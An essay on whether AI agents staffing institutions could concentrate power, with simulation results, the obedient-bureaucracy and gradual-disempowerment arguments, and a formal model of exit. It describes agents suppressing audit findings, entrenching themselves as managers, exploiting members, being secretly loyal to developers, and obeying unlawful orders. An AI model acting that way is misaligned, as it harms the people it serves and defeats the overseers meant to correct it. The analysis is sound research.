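# Could AI agents working inside institutions concentrate power?

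## What it means for agents to concentrate power inside an institution

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, memory and messages. Public bodies, firms, markets and online communities have started to give such agents roles that people used to fill. Many of these roles carry some power over others, even if it is only the power to reject an application. The question is whether that power could collect in a few hands once agents hold many of these roles. This could mean that critics are silenced, that nobody can displace the leaders, or that one centre decides for everyone.

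### Agents and institutions

A large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained on text, produces an agent's reasoning and actions. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress. The harness repeats these steps without a person directing each one. Much of what an agent does therefore depends on things outside the model. *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), lists memory, tools, assigned roles and institutional rules among them, so the same model may behave quite differently in two offices.

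An institution, such as a ministry, firm, market or online community, is a lasting set of roles and rules that determines who may decide what. The sociologist Max Weber (1947) wrote in *Open and Closed Relationships* that the "order" of a social relationship can make some members "representatives", whose actions bind the others for better or worse.

An agency that pays housing benefit might use AI agents for all its case officers, auditors and press staff. The case officers decide claims, the auditors check a sample of the decisions, and the press staff answer journalists and publish the figures. A human director runs the agency, a software company supplies the agents, and a supervising agent hands out the work and settles disputes. When a case-officer agent refuses a claim, the agency has refused it, and the claimant goes without the money.

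### Power concentration and its signs

Power concentration is a lasting shift of decisions or resources to fewer hands that leaves others less able to reverse it. If the agents process claims twice as fast as people did, the agency can do more, but power has not become concentrated because nobody in the agency has gained power over anyone else. Power also hasn't become concentrated if the director takes over all large claims for a month while a tribunal can overturn her decisions as easily as before.

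*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, uses a broader definition that also includes the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours worries about something far bigger, a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. One benefits agency could never have that much power, though it might still become much harder to challenge. Concentration is also not a disaster in itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts that it will lead to catastrophe still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

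Inside an institution, concentration can take the form of censorship, elite closure or centralised control.

Censorship is the use of authority to stop others from saying or learning something. In the agency, an auditor agent might find that case officers wrongly refuse one claim in ten, and the supervising agent might delete the finding before it reaches the press staff. The observable signs are messages, reports or answers that someone tried to send or obtain and that an authority blocked. If the agency keeps logs, an outsider can count them. The count will include harmless cases, such as the agency withholding claimants' medical records. Blocked material matters for concentration only if others would need it in order to object. The count will also miss tactics that don't block speech. 80,000 Hours uses the wider term "epistemic interference" for anything that erodes people's ability to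 understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests, and a press office could do that by flooding journalists with misleading figures.

Elite closure is a state in which those who hold office or influence keep it and others cannot get in. The idea comes from the sociology of social closure. Weber called a relationship closed in so far as its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. Members want openness when newcomers would improve their position, and closure when they expect to gain from a monopoly. Weber observed that guilds and ancient city-states sometimes sought more members for security and sometimes restricted membership to protect its value. Closure can also happen within a group, when a few members make its offices or advantages permanently their own. Frank Parkin built a theory of class on closure in *Marxism and Class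 Theory* (1979). His definition, as quoted in the London Review of Books' review, is that groups seek to maximise their rewards by restricting opportunities to "a limited circle of eligibles". He called attempts by the excluded to win back a share "usurpationary" closure.

The sign of elite closure is turnover near zero, where turnover is the share of elections in which a new office holder replaces the old one. If the agency's agents elect a chief auditor every quarter and the same agent wins for years, that is a reason to suspect closure, but it doesn't prove it. Weber and Parkin explain closure by what insiders want, and turnover can be low without anyone wanting it to be. In the elections among agents in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), incumbents kept winning because challengers split the vote against them. A chief auditor could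 also keep winning by being very good at the job, so one also has to check whether bad auditors are ever voted out.

Under centralised control, one person, body or agent decides for all the others. The opposite is polycentric governance, in which members can choose between several independent centres of decision. That choice strengthens exit, which means a member's leaving a group or leader to the leader's disadvantage. The sign of centralised control is the share of decisions that one centre makes. If three regional offices used to settle disputed claims and the supervising agent now settles 95 in every 100, control has centralised, however many other agents still work there. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems that serve authoritarian ends, also considers data. It calls a system centralised to the extent that executive authorities control it and that it connects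 many sources of data, and it finds that fewer institutions can then veto or constrain the system.

However, counting decisions can be misleading, because a hundred case-officer agents that appear to decide separately may all be applying one instruction from one source.

### Who holds the power

Suppose the agency's press agents stop giving out the error rate. The director may have ordered this, the supplier may have set its agents to decline such questions for every customer, or the supervising agent may have ruled the figure confidential on its own. A journalist gets the same refusal in each case. The remedy in the first case is to replace or overrule the director, in the second to replace or regulate the supplier, and in the third to rewrite the rules under which one agent may command another.

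Political writing is mostly about people who command agents. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to an institution's leaders. Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* gives the underlying idea that rulers used to need the cooperation of many people, who could refuse.

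Suppliers have a less visible kind of power, because they set what agents will and will not do. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers have commercial interests in how they configure agents, and most agents run on a provider's machines and can call only the outside services that the provider permits. Davidson and colleagues raise the possibility of a hidden form of this power, in which a system appears to serve its user but is secretly loyal to someone else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of firms' use of language models through programming interfaces. If that estimate is right, one company's default setting could affect many institutions at once.

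An agent can also have authority over other agents, for example as the supervising agent in the benefits agency or as a manager they elect. It might hold this authority on a person's behalf or exercise it in ways that no person chose.

These holders can gain at one another's expense, as when a government uses AI to strengthen its control over citizens. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also points out that several parties can lose control at once. A director who leaves every dispute to the supervising agent may find after a year that neither she nor the claimants can say how it decides. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into misuse by people, misaligned AI systems, and systemic effects that no single actor intends, and it places power concentration in the last group. That seems right for the gradual loss of control in the example, but less apt for a coup, which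 somebody has to plan.

Simulations mostly test the power of agents over other agents, so they don't directly test the political argument. The LessWrong post assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, so that the danger comes entirely from the operators. In the game that Seyedin and colleagues designed, agents have no operator to obey, and the prompt instructs each one to maximise its own total earnings. If an agent manager clings to office in that game, this is evidence about how agents treat one another under such an instruction, but it doesn't show that a minister with obedient agents would be harder to remove. Likewise, a simulation in which agents regularly vote out their managers wouldn't show that such a minister could be removed.

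### How a multi-agent simulation runs

A multi-agent simulation is an experiment in which many agents interact in an artificial setting under set rules. In the game from Seyedin and colleagues, five agents play for twenty rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the five. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one agent keeps its 20 while the other four contribute everything, that agent ends with 45.6, so each agent has a reason to freeload.

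In each round, the program sends each agent's language model a prompt containing the rules, the goal, the current state of play and the agent's role, which is either worker or manager. Workers see only the total in the pool, while the manager also sees what each agent contributed and has 10 tokens to spend on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from the target, and each token spent on rewards gives the target three. Because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next, the prompt also includes the history of the game, all public messages and any private messages other agents have sent to this one. The model replies in a fixed format with a contribution and, where the rules allow them, a public message, a private message and a vote. The program then works out the payoffs, applies the manager's punishments and rewards, and writes the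 results into the next prompt. Where the rules provide for elections, the agents choose a manager every five rounds.

In this setup, the manager has enough power to make freeloading unprofitable. An agent that freeloads while four others contribute fully gains 13.6 tokens, but the manager can take away 15 by spending five on punishment.

A same-model group is one whose agents all run on one language model, for instance five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with its own role and private messages. A mixed group runs on several models. The difference matters for elite closure. The same-model groups kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, whereas the mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Five copies of one model are less independent as voters than five people, because the copies share any habit the model has. A real agency that buys all its agents from one supplier may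 well be running a same-model group without having thought about it.

### What would count as evidence

People concentrate power too. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of online organisations that tried to govern themselves without a central authority, starts from the observation that human institutions drift towards centralisation in every period and field. If one office in the benefits agency ends up deciding everything, the same might have happened with only human staff. To show that agents are responsible, we therefore need to compare the institution with the same institution without agents, or with the same agents under other rules.

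*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language-model agents with people who played a game in groups of four. Each human group stayed together for ten rounds, and its members could pay to punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. The agents' punishment did not follow the human pattern. The punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted what it would deal out in the next (correlations were between -0.13 and +0.12), so such agents are unlikely to start feuds. Findings about human groups under a given set of rules therefore cannot simply replace a test with agents.

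Seyedin and colleagues instead compared rules, pairing their treatments with close controls. To measure what an elected manager added to the mixed groups, they reran the same groups without one. In five of the six mixes, the share of turns in which an agent contributed anything to the pool fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points, so the managers were doing some good as well as holding on to office. They ran each set-up only five times and report no measure of spread, so gaps of a few points in their results are weak evidence.

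The other requirement is persistence over time. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) let groups of 30 agents stay independent or hand their decisions to a self-interested "centre", which could exploit its members but could not stop them leaving. Across five matched pairs of simulations, authority gathered in a few centres, the centres exploited their members, members left, new groups formed, and the cycle began again. An observer would have reported centralised control at one moment and polycentric governance a little later. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that their game has no exit, so it cannot show whether the chance to leave would have weakened the managers' control. A fair test in the benefits agency would have to run through several elections for chief auditor and include a serious attempt by the director, the claimants or a rival agent to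 take a decision back.

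## Arguments that agents weaken the checks on power, and the replies

A director who wants to hide her agency's error rate needs help. Someone has to change the report and someone else has to mislead the journalists, and either of them can refuse or leak the real figure. Most arguments that AI agents will concentrate power begin with this dependence on people who can say no. Put as premises, the argument runs:

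1. Rulers and owners need the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people can refuse, leak, strike or leave, and the prospect of this limits what rulers and owners attempt.
3. AI agents can do these people's work.
4. Agents will follow orders that people would have refused.
5. So refusal loses its force, and power moves to whoever directs the agents.

The argument fails without the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. If agents did the work but refused the same orders that human staff would refuse, the director would be no better off.

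### Why those in charge need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that rulers depend on the people they rule. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. The paper's main evidence is the "rentier state", which lives largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a state has less need to tax, so its citizens take less part in politics, and it can use the income to keep elites and the army loyal. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) draws the same comparison and says that rentier states consistently have weaker democratic accountability.

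This is good evidence about taxes but weaker evidence about the other ways governments depend on people. An oil-rich government still employs human soldiers and clerks, so its history doesn't show what a government would do if it needed neither. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government becomes somewhat less dependent on its people.

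Repression takes a lot of labour too. The economist Lionel Page (2026) reports in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, the East German political police, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants towards its end. That was about one watcher for every 60 people in a population of about 16 million. An authoritarian state could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. This finding does not show whether buying the technology keeps governments in power.

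Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, extends the point to private owners. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she says that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI eventually to do most or all human work, which would remove that limit. A billionaire could also buy labour more easily, by copying AI workers instead of recruiting people who have particular skills and objections. This is a forecast, and Hadshar says that if AI stayed at its present level for ever, she would worry only about moderate concentration of a kind that has occurred before.

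### An obedient bureaucracy

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, base their argument on less capable agents, which match competent or expert people at many tasks but still need people to start or oversee them. They argue that a president's orders have always passed through a chain of officials and officers whose own judgement could slow those orders down, whereas developers build agents to carry out instructions. If agents ran large parts of the administration or the armed forces, leaders could wear the state "like an exoskeleton".

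The check that human officials provide can weaken long before agents do all the work. Suppose a minister orders 200 human case officers to reject claims from a district that voted against him, and each officer has a 2% chance of leaking the order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one officer leaks it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If agents replace all but ten of the officers, the chance falls to about 18%. The agents might object too, but 190 copies of one model share the same habits, so they add little to that chance. These numbers are only an illustration, because real officers influence one another and fear can silence a whole office at once. Human officials are not a dependable check in any case, since the Stasi found some 280,000 people to do its work.

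One reply is to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. Lazar and Cuéllar accept that developers could give agents something like a conscience, but they note that this is not the default and carries its own risks. One advantage over human refusal would be that if the supplier's model rejects the minister's order, the whole workforce does, so he can't simply look for a more compliant officer. However, he may be able to change the instructions, retrain the model or buy another one, and so get agents that comply. 80,000 Hours argues more generally that people in authority may remove safeguards when those become inconvenient.

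An agent's refusal restrains the minister only while someone else controls what the agent refuses. If the supplier controls this, it gains a veto over the state. If a court or parliament does, it needs its own way to check which instructions the agents run on.

### The older drift to oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels would have worried less about the loss of human officials. In *Political Parties* (1911), he asked why socialist parties and trade unions, which preached equality, ended up with entrenched leaders. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party. A large organisation can't settle everything in mass meetings, so it hands the work to full-time officials. These officials acquire skills the members lack and control the party's press and money. Most members are grateful or indifferent, and the leaders come to depend on their posts for income and status. Michels called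 this the iron law of oligarchy, and it doesn't require anyone to start with bad intentions.

In Michels's account, officials mostly serve the leadership that pays them, while Lazar and Cuéllar look to officials for resistance. Both could be right, because a party clerk who helps his leaders win every internal vote may still refuse to help them arrest their opponents. If so, replacing him with an agent removes a check on extreme orders but does little harm in ordinary times. Agents might even weaken the leaders' hold over members. Michels attributes much of this hold to leaders knowing more than members do, and members with capable agents of their own could read the accounts and the rule book for themselves. If the leaders choose and instruct those agents, though, the agents would serve the leaders, as the official party press does.

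The iron law of oligarchy also has exceptions. Lipset, Trow and Coleman, in *Union Democracy* (1956), studied the American printers' union, where two lasting parties competed and regularly replaced each other in office. They chose the union because it was an exception, so it is weak evidence of how common oligarchy is. But it shows that a large organisation can keep replacing its leaders when the opposition has an independent base. One could look for the same condition among agents.

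### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work in all three. This can happen without anyone giving an improper order. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because we have never seen what happens without it.

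Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. Most consumers earn their money by working, and firms produce what people want because people can pay for it. If agents take over the work, wages shrink and firms have less reason to serve households. This can happen without any firm wanting it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight is slower than its rivals and loses business to them. Employing people also means following minimum wage and safety rules and paying social contributions, while few equivalent duties apply to agents. People may then stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the agents harder to replace. Households could still be richer than today while having less and less say in economic decisions, or they could eventually be outbid for land and energy.

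Culture has had a different safeguard because ideas and customs need people to carry them. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to die out with them. Agents that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The episode shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread between models through text, but the harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

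Finally, the state depends on people to pay taxes, enforce its orders and interpret its laws. If AI firms provide most of its revenue and agents do most of the administration, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. If agents also draft and interpret legislation, citizens may need an agent just to find out what the law requires of them.

These losses can reinforce one another. Firms that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and profit more. Some remedies can also weaken people's leverage. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but lose their leverage as taxpayers, and the government gains leverage over them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that people who lost leverage in one area used to be able to resist using their leverage in another, as when workers without political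 rights could still strike. But AI could weaken economic, ideological, political and military leverage at the same time.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider an outcome in which a great deal of power passes to AI systems rather than to a small group of people. In that case the argument is wrong about where the power goes, even if it is right that most people lose it.

The strength of these arguments depends heavily on how far AI progress continues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stops before agents can handle hard cases, the people who handle them keep their leverage and may gain more. A period of rising wages wouldn't prove that this leverage will last, because in the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages first grow and then collapse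 before automation is complete. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the mechanisms they describe can operate without full automation. They also discuss the view that societies will adapt, as they did to printing and the internet, and reply that societies may have years to adapt this time instead of decades, with weaker institutions.

A more active reply is to require human decisions by law. Kulveit and colleagues list measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people forgo by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and a country that keeps its people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would base the safeguards on how the AI is used. A court could let AI draft internal research memos under light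 rules, but if AI recommended sentences or bail, the court would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, obtain a human signature and offer an appeal.

Requiring an official's signature may not be enough to preserve the check. An official who has to approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The law would also need to give officials enough time to examine each case and protect them when they refuse to sign. It would need a legislature and courts that the people who control the agency can't ignore. Such laws are therefore easier to pass and enforce while governments still depend on their citizens, which is a reason to act before the evidence of disempowerment is overwhelming.

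### Concentration without a coup

In Hadshar's scenario, the winners are easier to identify. Qureshi asks why anyone in a country like the United States would give up political rights that people fought for over decades, and Hadshar agrees that people would probably keep the vote. In her story, small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly rely on biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete on state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

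Turnover would be a poor warning sign, because office holders could lose every election while the same people went on making the important decisions. Detecting the problem would require checking whether a change of government still changes policy on the questions the oligarchs care about.

Power is far from extremely concentrated today. According to 80,000 Hours, electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, the largest national economy produces at most a quarter of world GDP, and every company's share is below 1%. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration might last if it came, because a single dominant power would lack the rivals that earlier regimes faced. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with countries that ran things differently. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the spoils, though she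 says it is unclear whether the technology will allow that.

Almost everyone would lose in this scenario, including many current elites, so one would expect them to unite against it. Hadshar replies that AI may make it harder for people to see what is happening. Information could arrive so quickly that journalists and courts have to let AI systems filter it.

Page describes how agents could instead help citizens hold politicians to account. Checking a politician's claims against the evidence and his past statements takes time and expertise, and agents could do it cheaply for everyone. Politicians who expected such checks would have less reason to make dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false. Their gains were comparable to those from ordinary internet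 searches, so the experiment suggests that AI can inform citizens but does not show that it shifts power towards them. His other example is Rosie, software from a Brazilian activist project launched in 2016. It flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results. Rosie shows that a small group can automate some oversight of powerful people with fairly simple technology, if it can get the records.

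Agents could also help citizens act together. Lazar and Cuéllar imagine agents that detect manipulation and advocates that organise people against a company or government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report a 2024 case in Taiwan in which 447 randomly selected citizens met in 44 virtual rooms to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. The case is encouraging, though the fall may have had other causes and the process relied on a parliament that was willing to listen.

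According to the main argument, that willingness will disappear. A claimant whose agent proves that the benefits agency broke its own rules still needs a court, an election or a strike that can make the agency stop. Better information helps people use the leverage they have. Better coordination may add to it, and Hadshar hopes the majority could become more powerful than before, but neither information nor coordination replaces the leverage of being needed at work.

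Cheap agents can also overload the channels citizens use to contact government agencies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that an agency flooded with plausible submissions may introduce complicated forms or paid fast tracks, which hurt people with the fewest resources. If the agency uses AI to sort the submissions instead, whoever configures the sorting decides which complaints the agency considers.

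The optimistic case therefore depends on whether citizens' agents serve each individual's interests. Page himself says they must, and that competition and transparency must keep AI companies from slanting what the agents say. In Hadshar's story, the companies that help pick the candidates could also supply the agents that voters use to assess those candidates. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) argues that each class of challenge AI creates for democracy comes with corresponding opportunities. That seems right, but the opportunities may go to people other than those who face the challenges.

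### When limits push the advantage elsewhere

A limit on power can work as intended and still fail to keep power dispersed. In a hypothetical society of equally brilliant agents, none of them greedy, every agent needs computing power. One gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to get further ahead. It can foresee that its dominance will eventually damage the whole society, but the others will suffer first, so it has little reason to stop. The others then cap how much computing power any agent may hold. The leader turns to better data or more efficient algorithms, or it tries to influence whoever sets the cap.

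The same thing can happen among people when one institution is strengthened to restrain another. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar gives the example of an audit that checks whether AI systems are secretly loyal to their developer. The audit would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but it would also stop a well-meaning company from building in a way to disable its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power. Government supervision of AI companies has a similar drawback, since it restrains the companies but gives officials more power to abuse.

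These examples show that one limit is rarely enough, but limits can still help. An agent that wanted computing power most presumably found it the easiest route to dominance, so a cap forces it onto a harder one and gives the others time. The others can also restrict how an advantage is used, for example by barring anyone above a certain size from helping to make rules. People are more likely to agree to such restrictions before they know who will become dominant. With AI, some companies and governments already have a fair idea who that will be, which makes agreement harder.

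Whether a given limit lets much power concentrate elsewhere is an empirical question. If regulators capped one supplier's share of public contracts, they could check some years later whether decision-making had spread more widely, or whether the same company now controlled the data centres its competitors rented.

### Buying a model, and its values with it

A government that buys the most capable AI models also adopts choices their developers made. Developers write a document, called a constitution or model specification, that sets out what a model should value, which topics it may discuss and what it should refuse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this transfers authority from elected officials to the people who write these documents. They compare it with SWIFT, the international payment-messaging network. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows it is under pressure, but a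 country that imports a model's values may never notice. The problem arises even though the model behaves exactly as its developer intended.

In the benefits agency, the supplier's defaults might determine how readily a case-officer agent suspects fraud, or whether it mentions the right to appeal without being asked. The agency could often change these defaults through its own instructions or further training. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge this, and they see the main risk in institutions that lack the skill or the mandate to make such changes.

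Suppliers do have a claim to some of this authority. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that they often know more than their customers about how to test a model and what its dangers are. But they don't bear the full consequences of each use, which the paper calls "authority without consequence". For example, the supplier of the benefits agents never has to face the claimant.

A dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic over AI safeguards escalated into a lawsuit. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced a defence agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but the two sides later disagreed about the model's safeguards, especially on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then treated the company as a supply-chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the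 lawsuit that followed, which named seventeen federal departments and agencies besides the Department of War. It also reports new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable rights of use for the government.

The dispute supports the claim that a supplier's values can constrain a state. It also shows that a powerful state can notice the constraint and punish the supplier, which a town council probably couldn't do. This creates a difficulty for people who worry about obedient bureaucracies, because a supplier that restricts domestic surveillance is refusing the state in the way human officials used to. If governments obtain permanent rights to use a model on their own terms, suppliers lose power over the state, and the public may lose a check on the government.

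The usual reply is that access to AI can be open and plural. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that the most advanced AI has no single centre of control, since the chain from models and computing power to applications and deployment crosses borders and no organisation holds all of it. This is some reassurance about the world as a whole, but less for a claimant whose agency has only one supplier.

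Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the models. A country or group of countries could then write its own values into one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see three obstacles: a few companies dominate the hardware supply chain, commercial suppliers offer easier integration and better guarantees, and someone still has to decide whose values go in. On the last point, they cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens drafted the constitution. The resulting models did about as well on safety measures as models trained on developer-written constitutions, and showed less bias.

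Open models weaken suppliers' control over institutions, but they can also strengthen leaders' control within them. A minister can run an open-weight model too, with no supplier in a position to object. *Who Can Say No?* notes that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

Using several suppliers avoids part of this problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies be able to switch suppliers without rebuilding their systems, and that they compare several models on the same cases. The benefits agency could run its auditors on a different model from its case officers. This would help most if parliament or an independent audit office bought and instructed the auditors, because a director who controls both models can stop both from reporting problems. Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI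 systems.

### What would test the argument

Most of the premises are empirical, but some are harder to test than others. Political scientists can study how much states depend on their citizens by following the same states before and after they gain a new source of income. Officials' refusal to carry out improper orders is harder to study because it works partly by deterrence. A minister who expects a leak never gives the order, so there is no refusal to record. Researchers could instead check whether improper instructions became more common, in records that courts later obtained, at agencies where automation has cut the number of people who see each instruction.

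Whether agents can do the work depends on how many cases they complete without human correction, including unusual ones. The easiest premise to test now is that they obey. Researchers can give the same unlawful order to agents and to people in the same role, and compare how often each group complies. They should also split the order into steps that each look harmless, since an agent that would reject the whole plan may carry out every step.

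Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion could be false if new checks had replaced the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems and the complexity of legislation. These indicators measure reliance on AI better than they measure lost influence. An agency that left 90% of its decisions to agents might become easier to challenge if it kept good records and handled appeals quickly. A more direct test would introduce agents in randomly chosen benefit offices, then compare how often and how quickly claimants and courts overturn wrong decisions in those offices and in the others.

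Some disagreements would remain after all this. Kulveit and colleagues' view is that people who are richer and better served but decide less have lost something, while others might think it a fair exchange. An experiment also can't settle whether a government or its AI supplier should have the final say over what an agent refuses to do.

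## Formal models: when members can hold a central agent to account

If leaders behave better when they need the people below them, how much they need each one should matter. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues model this with agents who can leave a leader who exploits them. Their formula gives how large a group can grow before one member's departure no longer deters the leader.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving, from "voice", which means complaining or organising from the inside. The model includes only exit. It also covers only agents' power over other agents and leaves out any human director or supplier.

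### Why agents join a group

Suppose 30 agents each run housing benefit for a different town, and each needs a fraud-checking system that costs κ = 12 per round, however many towns use it. An agent can pay for the system alone or join a group of m agents that split the cost equally. In a group, one agent, the centre, decides for all the members. Every other member loses ℓ = 3 per round, perhaps because the centre's rules don't suit its town. The centre doesn't bear this loss because it still controls its own affairs.

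An agent on its own pays κ, and a member pays κ/m + ℓ. Joining is therefore worthwhile if

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, or equivalently m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

In the example, κ/(κ − ℓ) is 12/9, or about 1.3, so two members are enough. Each member of a pair gives up 6 + 3 = 9 instead of 12. If ℓ were as large as κ, no group would be worth joining.

Members always pay less in larger groups, for example 4.2 per round in a group of ten and 3.4 in a group of 30. If cost were all that mattered, everyone would therefore join a single centre.

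### When the threat of leaving works

The centre can also exploit a member, for instance by moving its own town's cases ahead in the queue. This transfers d = 0.5 per round from the member to the centre. The member can't leave until the end of a fixed term of L rounds, when the member detects the exploitation and leaves with probability α. After each round, the arrangement continues with probability δ = 0.9, so later gains and losses count for less.

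Take L = 2 and α = 1. A centre that exploits one member from the start of a term expects to gain 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. For any L, the expected gain is

d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

Then the member leaves, and m − 1 agents have to cover the cost. The centre's own share rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), which is an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. The model assumes that nobody replaces the lost member, so the expected loss is

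αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) × 1/(1 − δ).

In a group of ten, the centre's share goes up from 1.20 to 1.33 per round, for an expected loss of 1.08. That is more than the 0.95 it would gain, so the centre does better by treating the member fairly. In a group of eleven, the expected loss is only 0.88, so exploitation pays. Requiring the loss to be at least as large as the gain, and cancelling 1/(1 − δ) on both sides, gives the general condition:

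m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L)).

The right-hand side is about 102 in the example. A group of ten satisfies the condition, since 10 × 9 = 90, but a group of eleven doesn't, since 11 × 10 = 110. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group accountable if it is small enough to meet the condition.

Agents have the most reason to join large groups, where the centre loses least if any one of them leaves. They join for the average saving, which grows with the group, but the centre's good conduct depends on how much one more member is worth to it, which shrinks as the group grows. The centre of a pair loses 6 per round if its only partner leaves, while the centre of a larger group loses about 0.014 if one of 30 members leaves.

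This limit also holds when the centre exploits several members at once. Each departure makes the remaining members more valuable, so exploiting several can't benefit the centre if exploiting one doesn't.

### Why there must be several centres

If no accountable group can have more than ten members, 30 agents need at least three centres. They can have at most 15, because every group needs at least two agents. The limits change with the length of the term and the reliability of exit:

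| Setting | Largest accountable group | Fewest centres for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| L = 2, α = 1 | 10 | 3 |
| L = 6, α = 1 | 5 | 6 |
| L = 2, α = 0.5 | 7 | 5 |

A longer term weakens accountability because the centre can exploit members for longer and the punishment is further away. Halving α reduces the maximum group size by less than half, because the formula limits roughly the square of that size.

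In practice, α is the probability that the member detects the exploitation multiplied by the probability that it then leaves. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret, which is a reason to expect weak detection. Some human evidence supports the model's link between monitoring and group size. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of Chilean fisheries often formed a single coalition of everyone when monitoring was cheap, but formed more and much smaller coalitions without monitoring.

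In some settings, no group is both large enough to be worth joining and small enough to hold its centre to account. With the values that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use in their simulations, this happens when the loss of control rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A group then needs at least ten members to be worth joining, but its centre stays accountable only if there are seven or fewer. The agents must either stay independent or accept a centre that has reason to exploit them.

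The upper limit also depends on how the centre benefits from its members. Sharing a fixed cost makes each additional member less valuable to the centre. If each member instead paid the centre a fee of 1 per round, losing a member would always cost the centre 1, and the limit would disappear. A company that earns the same profit on every customer is closer to this case, so the formula doesn't show that a large supplier of agents will treat its customers worse than a small one.

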